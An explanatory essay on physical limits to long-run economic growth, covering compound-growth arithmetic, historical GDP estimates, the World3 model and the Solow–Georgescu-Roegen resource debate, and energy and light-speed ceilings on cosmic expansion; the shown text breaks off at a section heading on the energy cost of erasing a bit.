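# Physical limits on long-run economic growth and what they imply for speeding growth up

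## Compound growth and what a ceiling is

Matter, energy and the speed of light limit how large an economy can become. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for several generations, and this growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the one before. Researchers have estimated how long growth could continue at today's rates before the economy needed more energy or atoms than anyone could reach. Their estimates run from a few centuries to about ten thousand years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

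Whether growth has a limit matters for ethics as well as physics. If compound growth could continue forever, even a slightly faster start would be enormously valuable. If output has a ceiling, faster growth mainly means reaching it sooner, while avoiding human extinction determines whether anyone reaches it at all. Some economists dispute the ceiling because they think value can keep rising on a fixed physical base, and some philosophers think faster growth can have lasting effects even with a ceiling. Artificial intelligence is relevant because machines that could do most human work might raise growth rates enough to reach the limits within decades.

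### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, contrasts this with a miser who puts $10 under the mattress each year, so the savings grow by a constant amount. By comparison, $100 invested at 7% interest earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and just over $8 in the third, and the total doubles about every ten years. The physicist Al Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, emphasizes that at a fixed growth rate the doubling time stays the same, however large the quantity becomes.

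A rough rule gives the doubling time as 70 divided by the percentage rate. The exact version covers any factor. After *t* years at growth rate *g*, a quantity has multiplied by (1 + *g*) raised to the power *t*. Set that equal to a target factor *F*, take logarithms, and

*t* = ln *F* / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling at 2% a year, that is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years.

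| Growth rate per year | Years to double | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 694 | 2,083 |
| 2% | 35 | 349 | 1,046 |
| 3% | 23 | 234 | 701 |
| 15% | 5 | 49 | 148 |

Under compound growth, the time it takes to reach a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's height, so the size of a limit matters surprisingly little. If a ceiling turns out to be a thousand times higher than everyone had thought, growth at 2% a year takes 349 more years to reach it, whether the old ceiling was ten times today's level or ten trillion times. The 1972 chapter includes a French children's riddle about a water lily that doubles in size daily and covers a pond on the thirtieth day. The lily covers half the pond on the twenty-ninth day, and would cover a thousand ponds by about day forty.

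Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, write the same relation as *t* = *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* depends on the logarithm of the limit's size. A large error in the estimated size of a resource therefore shifts the date only modestly, while doubling the growth rate roughly halves the wait. They worry that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year, which would cut every wait in the table by almost four fifths.

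There are two kinds of physical limit. Sunlight is a flow, so its use can rise until it matches the supply and then stay there. In the strict sense, a "ceiling" is a level like this, which a quantity can reach and hold. Fuel is a stock, and growing use empties it. A stock that would last a million years at today's rate of use lasts about 500 years if use grows by 2% a year, and once it is gone, use cannot be held at any level.

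All this depends on growth staying exponential. A civilisation that must spread through space for new resources can travel no faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at best with the cube of time. Increasing that volume a thousandfold then takes nine times as long as the whole expansion so far, so the size of the limit again has a large effect on how long growth can last.

### How unusual present growth is

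Economists usually measure an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the total value added in producing goods and services in a year. The economist Naudé calculated in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) that world GDP grew by an average of 1.84% a year from 1750 to 2023, a rate that doubles it every 38 years. Recent growth is faster. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years.

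Earlier growth was hardly visible within a lifetime. In the series Naudé uses, inflation-adjusted world output was about $247 billion in the year 1, $285 billion in 1000 and $871 billion in 1700. On average it doubled about every 940 years, with most of the increase after 1000. Naudé also gives a pre-industrial doubling time of 6,000 years for the global economy, but that figure comes from the Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?*, where it describes output per person. Output per person grew by about 0.01% a year before 1750 and has grown by about 1.5% a year since. Before 1750, total output grew faster than output per person because population was also growing.

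These early figures are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines World Bank figures from 1990 onward with earlier growth rates from two successive versions of the estimates begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, finds only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice. One of them, by the economist Brad De Long, is the Bank of England's source. Naudé acknowledges that the flat early stretch partly reflects numbers filled in where records are missing. Central Banking's *Andy Haldane rethinks traditional growth narrative* reports that Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, came to believe that growth did not "flatline" before the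 Industrial Revolution.

The main contrast, between slow early growth and fast modern growth, would survive any plausible revision of the historical estimates. If world output had grown by 1.84% a year from the year 1 to 1700, it would have had to start at about two cents to reach its 1700 level, so growth at the modern rate must be recent. The only historical figure this calculation needs is output in 1700.

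Holden Karnofsky, who writes on philanthropy and the long-term future, argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth this fast also has to be temporary. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. People dispute whether an economy needs atoms in proportion to its value. If Karnofsky is right, though, growth can continue at this rate for only about eighty more centuries. Growth could slow to nothing, a catastrophe could end it, or it could speed up and reach the limits sooner. By the same reckoning, an economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years.

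### Four things that "growth" can mean

"Growth" can mean growth in energy use, tonnage of materials, GDP or how well people's lives go, and these have changed at different rates. Arguments about limits go wrong most easily when the word changes meaning partway through.

Nachtrieb and Smith's figures show that energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. In 2025 it grew by 1.7%, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026), while the energy needed per unit of GDP fell by about 2%. That fall accounts for the gap between 1.7% growth in energy use and roughly 3.5% growth in output.

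Materials are the sand, metal ores, fossil fuels, crops and timber that people extract or harvest. Extraction rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion in 2020, according to a United Nations assessment reported in Down To Earth's *UNEA-6*. That is growth of about 2.5% a year. The assessment, the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024), projects a further 60% rise by 2060 if policy does not change, which would be growth of only about 1.2% a year.

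GDP adds up different goods and services by their prices. A haircut and a tonne of steel count equally if they sell for the same amount, and a better medicine can count for more than a worse one made of the same chemicals. So GDP can grow faster than its physical inputs, and it has, though not by much for materials. The International Resource Panel's earlier *Global Resources Outlook* (2018) reports that world GDP has quadrupled since 1970 while material extraction rose 3.4-fold. Output per tonne therefore improved by less than a fifth in nearly half a century. Physical limits apply directly to joules and tonnes, but they limit GDP only through the value people can get from each joule and tonne. The most contested step in the argument is whether that value has a maximum.

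Haldane (2018) acknowledged in *Ideas and institutions*, an Oxford speech that otherwise praised growth, that GDP can be a highly imperfect measure of wellbeing. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that wellbeing depends on relationships, a sense of purpose, health, leisure and other things besides consumption. Economic models mostly use consumption to stand for all of these because it is easier to handle.

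Even within such a model, extra income adds less and less enjoyment. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey illustrated this in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) with a made-up scale on which a family income of £500 a year yields 5 units of enjoyment, £1,000 yields 6, £2,000 yields 7 and £5,000 yields 8, where the scale stops. Ramsey called the maximum obtainable rate of enjoyment "Bliss" and assumed that economic causes alone could never push enjoyment beyond some finite rate, so wellbeing would have a ceiling even if GDP had none.

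### Saturation

Growth towards a ceiling usually slows before reaching it. The 1972 chapter explains this slowing through feedback loops. In a positive loop, growth feeds on itself, as when more people have more babies or more factories make more machines for factories. A negative loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Growth levels off when the negative loops become as strong as the positive ones.

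The simplest mathematical model of growth toward a ceiling is the S-shaped logistic curve. The growth rate starts near its full value and falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so the quantity grows at half the full rate when it is at half the ceiling, and barely grows near the top. For example, a quantity that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and initially grows at 2% a year reaches 1% of its ceiling after 117 years and 10% after 238 years. It reaches half the ceiling in year 349, when steady 2% growth would have reached the ceiling itself, and takes another 232 years to reach 99%.

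For the first two centuries, an observer inside this economy would see steady growth and little sign of a limit. A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. Real growth also doesn't always level off smoothly like a logistic curve. A population or an industry that lives off a stock of fuel can overshoot any level it could sustain and then fall back.

### Sooner, better, or not at all

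If the S-shaped curve plots how good each year is against time, a speed-up slides the curve to the left, so the same things happen in the same order, but earlier. A trajectory change alters the shape of the long run itself, for instance by raising or lowering the level at which the curve flattens. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's wording for existential risks, which "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". They also count a future in which people survive but remain locked in a drastically worse condition.

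A ceiling changes how much a speed-up is worth. Without one, a world that gets ten years ahead at 2% growth is 22% richer at every later date, and the absolute gap widens for ever. With a ceiling, the gap closes once both worlds have levelled off, and the faster world's lasting gain is its ten-year head start. Ramsey's paper already contains the relevant calculation, which Ramsey credits to John Maynard Keynes. If a nation saves a little less this year, it postpones its whole approach to Bliss by some fraction of a year, and the loss is that fraction multiplied by the difference between Bliss and present enjoyment. Conversely, moving the approach forward by a year replaces one year at today's level with one year at the ceiling. That gain may be large, but it is fixed and, unlike the value of preventing extinction, does not depend on how long the plateau lasts.

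### Whether later means less

Comparing these gains requires adding up wellbeing across time. The standard method, which Greaves sets out, is to multiply the wellbeing in each year by a weight for that year and sum the results. Someone who gives later years less weight merely because they are later has a pure time preference. The argument about ceilings assumes no such preference, so a happy life in the year 5000 counts as much as the same life now. Karnofsky defends the interest in distant limits on similar grounds in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, arguing that if all persons matter equally, most of what matters probably lies far in the future, because most people will live then.

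Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put the habit down to weakness of imagination. He treated discounting money as a separate matter. Anyone who can lend at 5% should be indifferent between £100 today and £105 next year, whatever they think about future people. An extra pound also does less for a rich descendant than for a poorer ancestor. The Ramsey equation combines this effect with pure time preference, which is discounting enjoyment only because it comes later. It sets the discount rate on consumption equal to the rate of pure time preference plus the growth rate of consumption multiplied by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The growth term remains even if pure time preference is zero, so a person can reject pure time preference and still discount the returns on a railway. The chance that the future never arrives is a further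 reason to give it less weight, and is also separate from pure time preference.

For those who do have a pure time preference, the size of the rate matters a great deal. Ramsey's example was a rate that halves the value of enjoyment every century, roughly 0.7% a year. If wellbeing stayed constant for ever, everything after year 350 would then be worth about 13 years of the present, enough for the long run to affect the calculation. At 3% a year it would be worth about nine hours. At that rate, a ceiling centuries away and whatever happens on the plateau have almost no weight, which restores almost all of the case for faster growth now.

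Ramsey was drawn to both attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) describes an after-dinner talk he gave to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, a few years before the paper. In it he treated the eventual death of everything as having almost no present value at compound discount. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey used a personal discount rate with friends and a public one in the *Economic Journal*. The argument about ceilings depends only on the public rate.

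## The 1970s: finite resources and the economists' answer

Ramsey's model of saving had two inputs, labour and capital, and so did nearly all growth theory over the next forty years, which left out natural resources such as coal, ore and soil. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process*, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen (1971) complained that textbooks drew the economy as a closed circle between production and consumption, with nothing entering from nature or returning to it. Within three years several leading growth theorists had added a finite resource to their models. They found that consumption could still be sustained for ever, a conclusion Georgescu-Roegen regarded as a trick.

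### Coal burns only once

Georgescu-Roegen's main example was a steam train. Burning coal makes steam that drives the train, and the heat ends up in the air. By the first law of thermodynamics, the total amount of energy stays the same. But the energy that could do work when it was in the coal ("free" energy, in Georgescu-Roegen's terms) can no longer do so once it is spread thinly through the atmosphere ("bound" energy). Under the second law, or entropy law, free energy in an isolated system turns into bound energy, and the total free energy never increases. Entropy is roughly a measure of how much of a system's energy is already bound.

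Georgescu-Roegen argued that if people could use the energy in a lump of coal again and again, scarcity would hardly exist, because a growing population could use the existing stock more often. Since they can't, every use of a fuel leaves less for later users. In a passage that Lozada (2017) quotes, he wrote that producing a Cadillac destroys low entropy that could have gone into a plow or a spade, and so reduces the number of human lives in the future.

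He came to believe that matter degrades too, so that scattered minerals eventually cannot be recovered. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019), a history of the dispute, counts this among his most controversial claims. The usual objection is that people can gather scattered atoms with enough energy, and the Earth receives a steady supply from the sun.

### World3

*The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, appeared the next year. It used a computer model called World3, which the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) traces to the work of Jay Forrester. Forrester was the MIT professor who founded system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that affect one another.

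World3 contains a small number of stocks, including population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. Each changes only through flows in and out, such as births and deaths for population, and the size of each flow depends on the other stocks. Starting in 1900, the computer calculates the flows over a short interval, updates the stocks and repeats until 2100.

Much of the collapse in World3 comes from the growing share of capital needed to obtain resources as they run down. The model treats all fuels and minerals as a single stock, assumed to equal 250 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use. Industry mines the best deposits first, and poorer ones need more equipment. While more than about 60% of the original stock remains, industry devotes 5% of its capital to obtaining resources. When half remains, it needs 10%. When 30% remains, it needs half of all its capital,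 which leaves little for making anything else. Investment then falls below the wear and tear on machines, so capital shrinks, which reduces output and investment further.

This happens in the "standard run", in which people go on behaving much as they did between 1900 and 1970. According to a commentary on the website Resilience, industrial output in the run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. The authors used the run to illustrate the system's tendencies and did not claim to predict dates.

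Finding more resources doesn't help much if use keeps growing. At 2% growth a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 90, and a supply twice as large lasts about 121. Doubling the stock in the model let industry grow large enough for pollution to cause the collapse instead. In the runs that stayed level to 2100, people deliberately stopped the growth of both population and capital.

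### How the projections have held up

Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared World3 with thirty years of data in 2008 and with forty years in 2012, and both times the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with newer data in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) and found that two others fitted best. In one, resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technology improves very fast and the decline is gentler. In both, growth in industrial output and food stops within about a decade.

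Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the 2005 version of World3 to match the historical record more closely. Much like the standard run, their version overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most peaks are somewhat higher and a few years later. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they varied 35 parameters to fit eight data series. With so many adjustable parameters, quite different settings might fit the past almost equally well. According to the blog post *Limits to Growth Update*, Berndt Warm has since used motor vehicle production as a stand-in for all industry and found signs of a later, more gradual downturn. Data from one industry are weak evidence for when a global peak will occur.

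These comparisons are better evidence that World3 reproduces growth than that it predicts the end of growth. Before a peak, a path that will collapse looks much like one that will level off, which is why the best-fitting scenario, and with it the predicted cause of the decline, could change between 2012 and 2021. The data needed to tell these paths apart are only now arriving. World GDP is still growing, but it includes services and could keep rising for a while after industrial output peaks.

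### Output from a vanishing resource

World3 has no prices, which Robert Solow, the MIT economist whose 1956 model was the standard theory of growth, considered its worst defect. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, recycle more and switch to other metals. Solow told an audience of economists in December 1973 that he had been "suckered into reading *The Limits to Growth*" like everyone else, and had decided to find out what economic theory had to offer on the subject.

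The best-known sentence from that lecture is "The world can, in effect, get along without natural resources," which Fix (2020) quotes at the start of *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* In the lecture, the claim holds if people can very easily substitute other inputs for resources. Georgescu-Roegen later quoted it without that condition.

Solow's own 1974 model uses a more demanding case, in which production always needs some of the resource. Output *Q* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and the flow of resources *R*, which comes out of a finite stock:

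*Q* = *K*ᵃ × *R*ᵇ × *L*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and *b* and *c* are the corresponding percentages for resources and labour. In competitive markets, the exponents also equal the shares of national income that go to the owners of each input.

Output is zero without resources, but a tiny flow of them can support any level of output if there is enough capital. Solow said he chose the function partly for this reason. If output per tonne had an upper limit, a finite stock could yield only a finite total output, and the only consumption that people could maintain for ever would be zero.

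Whether the model allows constant consumption depends on how quickly resource use can fall as capital grows. If output and the number of workers stay fixed, the resource flow needed is inversely proportional to *K* raised to the power *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, doubling the capital cuts the need for resources to an eighth. If society also invests the same amount every year, capital grows linearly and annual resource use falls roughly like 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, which adds up to a finite total. If *a* equals *b*, it falls like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total eventually exceeds any finite stock.

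Consumption can therefore last for ever only if *a* is greater than *b*, that is, if capital's share exceeds the resource's share. Solow proved that no investment plan can avoid this condition. When it holds, a small stock of the resource is enough. If capital starts at 15 times yearly investment, then with the exponents above, all future use adds up to seven and a half years' use at the initial rate. A society with a smaller stock must accept lower output, but its stock can always support some level.

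This result depends on capital never wearing out. If machines lose a fixed percentage of their value each year, the cost of upkeep rises with the amount of capital, and constant output can't cover a cost that keeps growing. Substitution alone is then not enough, and technical progress is needed.

Joseph Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, gave the conditions under which it can. Suppose progress raises the output from given inputs by 0.5% a year. With *b* at 0.1, this is equivalent to making each tonne of the resource go 5% further every year. A constant population can then cut its resource use by 5% a year without losing any output, and its total future use equals 20 years of use at the initial rate. If the population is growing, this resource-saving progress has to be faster than population growth. With *a* at 0.3, output could even grow by up to 0.7% a year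 for ever on a finite stock.

Even if consumption could be kept up, people might choose to let it fall. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), asked which path gives the most total enjoyment if society counts later enjoyment for less. As capital piles up beside a dwindling resource, extra capital earns less and less. Once its return drops below the discount rate, consumption sinks towards zero on the best path by this standard, even when *a* exceeds *b*. Stiglitz included progress and found that, on the best path, consumption per head grows in the long run only if resource-saving progress is faster than the discount rate.

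### How easily can capital replace resources?

Cobb-Douglas is the borderline case, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. This elasticity is the percentage by which producers shift their mix of inputs, say from a resource to capital, when the relative price changes by 1%. If it is above one, production is possible without the resource. If it stays below one, output per tonne of the resource has a maximum and, without technical progress, consumption must eventually collapse.

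Solow and Stiglitz pointed to estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put the elasticity above one. Stiglitz added evidence from incomes in a paper for Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), the proceedings of a conference where the two camps met. If substitution were hard, the owners of an increasingly scarce resource should collect a growing share of national income. Landowners had once received as much as half, but by the 1970s they received far less, even though there were many more people per acre.

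Stiglitz also admitted that this evidence is weak, because the elasticity that matters is the one that applies when the resource is almost gone, and nobody has data from that situation. Georgescu-Roegen, who was there to comment, agreed, and compared relying on such evidence to watching one person up to the age of thirty and concluding that people never develop hardened arteries. He said that past data came from a "mineralogical bonanza" and would support any hypothesis of continuous growth.

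### The conjuring trick

Georgescu-Roegen's main charge at the conference was that Solow and Stiglitz had performed a "conjuring trick". He argued that capital is made of materials, so accumulating it would use up the resource it was meant to replace. Couix shows that this argument fails as it stands. In the model, new capital comes out of output, which already takes resources to produce, and the resource still suffices because output per tonne of it rises fast enough.

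So the objection has to be to the rise itself. Georgescu-Roegen granted that a better design can sometimes provide the same service with less matter or energy, but he insisted that there must be a limit. His physical model was the limit on heat engines that Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of that heat into work, whatever its design. This limits the work obtained per joule of heat, but Georgescu-Roegen did not show how it implies a limit on economic value per joule. He accepted that low entropy is necessary for value but not sufficient, since poisonous mushrooms have low entropy but no economic value.

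His former student Herman Daly revived the charge in the journal *Ecological Economics* in 1997. Daly wrote that in the Solow-Stiglitz model, a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. That would violate the conservation of mass, and nobody disputes this when the cake is measured by weight.

The journal's editors invited both economists to answer. Solow replied that the entropy law had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that the law already stops anyone from burning the same lump of coal twice. One of two defences in Stiglitz (1997), *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, was that economists measure output by the value of its services, not by weight, so output per tonne can rise even though mass is conserved. Soda cans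 had come to need far less aluminium, and a pocket calculator could do the work of pounds of older machinery. Robert Ayres, an ecological economist who shared many of Daly's concerns, also doubted that there is a finite limit to the services a given material can provide.

The can is an awkward example for Stiglitz, since below some weight it would be too weak to hold the drink. The calculator suits the argument better, because a new product provided the same service in a quite different way. Neither example settles whether such replacements can continue without limit.

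Stiglitz's other defence was that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Economists wrote them as if they ran to infinity, he said, but "no one takes these limits seriously". In 1979 he had called it obvious that exponential growth cannot continue, if only because the mass of people would one day exceed the mass of the Earth. Georgescu-Roegen asked why, in that case, economists had spent years selling a theory of development built on exponential growth. The question was fair, since Solow's condition is about what people can maintain for ever and has little meaning over 60 years.

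### From particular materials to totals

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz assumed no maximum output per unit of resource because that made the mathematics interesting and tractable. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly assumed a maximum but did not show how physical limits become limits on value.

Most of the dispute, though, was about oil, copper and similar materials on Earth over the next century or so, and substitution is a good answer there. In 2009 Solow wrote that the more realistic way to think about the very long run was in terms of a "backstop technology", meaning a renewable source such as sunlight or wind that takes over as fuels run down. Couix sees this as something of a concession, because Solow's 1974 model had no such source.

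A backstop replaces one source of energy with another, but nothing replaces energy itself. Even an economy that runs entirely on sunlight faces limits on the energy it can collect, the waste heat its planet can shed and the number of atoms within reach. Such an economy can easily keep consumption constant because its resource flow never runs out, but raising output is hard once that flow stops growing. In the Cobb-Douglas model with steady technical progress, output still rises because the function has no limit on the value people can get from a joule. The physicist Tom Murphy later challenged economists on this assumption.

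## Before 2005: how much energy, matter and computation physics allows

More than a decade before *The Limits to Growth*, physicists began working out limits on how much energy a civilisation could use. They wanted to know how a civilisation around another star might show up in a telescope.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for objects that glow strongly in the infrared. He reasoned that a civilisation with growing industry would eventually surround its star with collectors to capture all the star's energy. The collectors must give off as much energy as they absorb, and at their distance from the star they would do so as infrared.

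Dyson expected growth to bring this about quickly. In a passage that the blog post *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (Preposterous Universe, 2008) quotes, he estimated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. He also found that Jupiter has enough building material. Its mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, and taking the planet apart would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. A rigid shell would be unstable, so Nachtrieb and Smith describe a swarm of separate collectors in orbit.

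In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they use. Type I was humanity's level at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes the original figures, converted here to modern units. Later writers usually take Type I to mean a civilisation that uses all the energy available on its planet. Kardashev calculated that growth of 1% a year would take humanity to Type II in 3,200 years.

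### The energy ceilings

Nachtrieb and Smith put present energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or an average of 20 trillion watts. The table compares this with increasingly large supplies of starlight. The figure for the Earth comes from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018), and those for the Sun, the galaxy and the reachable universe come from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). The row for nearby stars uses Nachtrieb and Smith's method.

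| Ceiling | Power in watts | Multiple of present use | Years to reach at 2% growth | Least travel time at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,600 | 460 | none |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 1,550 | minutes |
| Stars within 150 light years | 2 × 10³¹ | 10¹⁸ | 2,100 | 150 years |
| The galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2,830 | over 50,000 years |
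| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³³ | 3,870 | 30 billion years for half of it |

The growth in the last two rows is physically impossible. Growth at 2% would need the whole galaxy's starlight in under 3,000 years, but nothing sent from Earth could cross more than a small part of the galaxy in that time. So 2% growth in energy use has to end earlier, around the third row. The top row is optimistic too, because energy use would probably overheat the Earth's surface before reaching that scale.

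Ord puts humanity's present power use at 12 trillion watts instead of 20 trillion, which would delay every date by only 26 years. A different growth rate can move the dates by centuries. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, the Western rate at the time, and calculated that humanity would need a Dyson swarm by 2400. Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation with 2.6%, the average since 1850, and got 3140. They cite a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for the view that a thousand years could be enough to build a swarm, but call this a significant engineering challenge.

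### Fuel and atoms

Ord notes that the smallest stars should burn for trillions of years, so a civilisation could live on starlight at any of these levels for a very long time. Fuel on Earth would run out sooner. The largest stock is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that it holds more than twenty million times the energy of all the coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. It would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 1,000 years if use grew by 2% a year.

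The mass of stars could supply more energy than their light does. Ord points out that a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its whole life, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. If people could feed the entire Sun into a black hole and capture the light, it could sustain 2% annual growth in energy use for about 2,700 years, over a thousand years longer than sunshine could. Nobody knows how to do this.

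Atoms are different because using them doesn't destroy them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's figures of roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms in the solar system and 10⁷⁰ in the galaxy. If material extraction grew by 2% a year from its 2020 level, the total extracted would equal the mass of the Earth in about 1,050 years. Recycling could put that date off, and perfect recycling could keep a fixed amount of matter in use indefinitely, but it could not supply an economy that needs more matter in use every year.

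Much of the matter in the universe may also be unusable. Ord estimates that 98% is either dark matter, which no one knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. If use grows 2% a year, losing 98% of a stock makes it run out only about 200 years sooner.

### Why the speed of light ends exponential growth

Suppose a civilisation uses everything inside a sphere of radius *R*, and the edge of the sphere moves outwards at speed *v*. The volume is 4π*R*³/3. Each year the sphere gains a thin outer layer whose volume is its surface area, 4π*R*², multiplied by *v*. Dividing the gain by the existing volume gives the growth rate of the volume:

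growth rate = 4π*R*²*v* / (4π*R*³/3) = 3*v*/*R*

Nothing can make *v* larger than the speed of light *c*, so the volume can grow at a rate of at most 3*c*/*R*, which falls as the sphere gets bigger. If resources are spread evenly, their supply can keep growing at rate *g* only while 3*c*/*R* is at least *g*, that is, until

*R* = 3*c*/*g*

If distance is in light years and time in years, *c* is 1, so the largest radius is 3/0.02 = 150 light years at 2% growth and 300 light years at 1%.

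Mullan and Haqq-Misra give a density of nearby stars equivalent to about one per 250 cubic light years, so a sphere with a radius of 150 light years holds about 57,000 of them. If they were all as bright as the Sun, energy use growing at 2% a year would equal their combined light output after about 2,100 years. Most nearby stars are fainter than the Sun, but if the combined output were ten times smaller, energy use would reach it only 116 years sooner.

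From then on, resources can grow no faster than the cube of time, and each doubling takes about a quarter longer than the one before. The first doubling beyond 150 light years takes 39 years, the next 49 and the one after that 62. The highest possible growth rate falls to 1% at 300 light years and 0.1% at 3,000. In practice it would fall faster, because the galaxy's stars lie mostly in a thin disc. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows only with the square of the distance.

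If ships can travel no faster than a tenth of the speed of light, the radius at 2% growth shrinks to 15 light years, a sphere that would contain about 57 stars, and growth reaches the limit about 345 years earlier.

Von Hoerner made this argument in 1975 for a population growing at 2% a year, and got a radius of about 50 parsecs, or 160 light years. Colin McInnes named the limit the "light cage" in 2002. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), McInnes assumed 1% growth from a sphere the size of the Earth and found a radius of 300 light years, reached after 8,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's method also gives 300 light years at 1% growth, but reached about 4,400 years from now, because they start from present energy use rather than the Earth's volume.

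According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes thought that a civilisation reaching the light cage must either collapse or deliberately stop growing. The geometry alone doesn't force that choice. A population that kept growing at 2% regardless of its supplies would risk collapse, but a civilisation whose growth slowed as resources became scarce could keep expanding at its edge for a very long time, by a smaller percentage each year.

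### The reachable universe

Even this slower expansion has an end, because the space between clusters of galaxies is stretching faster and faster. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between clusters will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A beam of light sent out today will therefore cover a shrinking fraction of the distance between one galaxy and the next. Ord calculates that it will never get past galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away.

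That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle see today. Anything slower than light could reach fewer. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could travel only a tenth of the distance, and so reach a thousandth of the galaxies.

The limit shrinks each year that people wait. Light that leaves a year later ends up about one light year short, and Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year pass out of reach for good. A sphere with a radius of *R* light years loses about 3/*R* of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light year. With *R* at 16.5 billion, that is roughly one part in 5 billion. A million years of delay would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 0.02%, and a billion years by about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain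 reachable.

Losing three galaxies can sound enormous or negligible, because they hold hundreds of billions of stars but are a tiny proportion of the total. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the proportion is what matters and that it gives humanity no reason for "a desperate rush" to the stars. For example, a year spent improving spacecraft makes up for the delay if it raises their speed by one part in 5 billion.

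Stars also burn fuel in the meantime, and how much that loss matters depends on technology. If starlight is the only usable source of energy, every year of delay wastes a year of it. But Ord notes that if people could release a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight that escaped before they arrived would be insignificant.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

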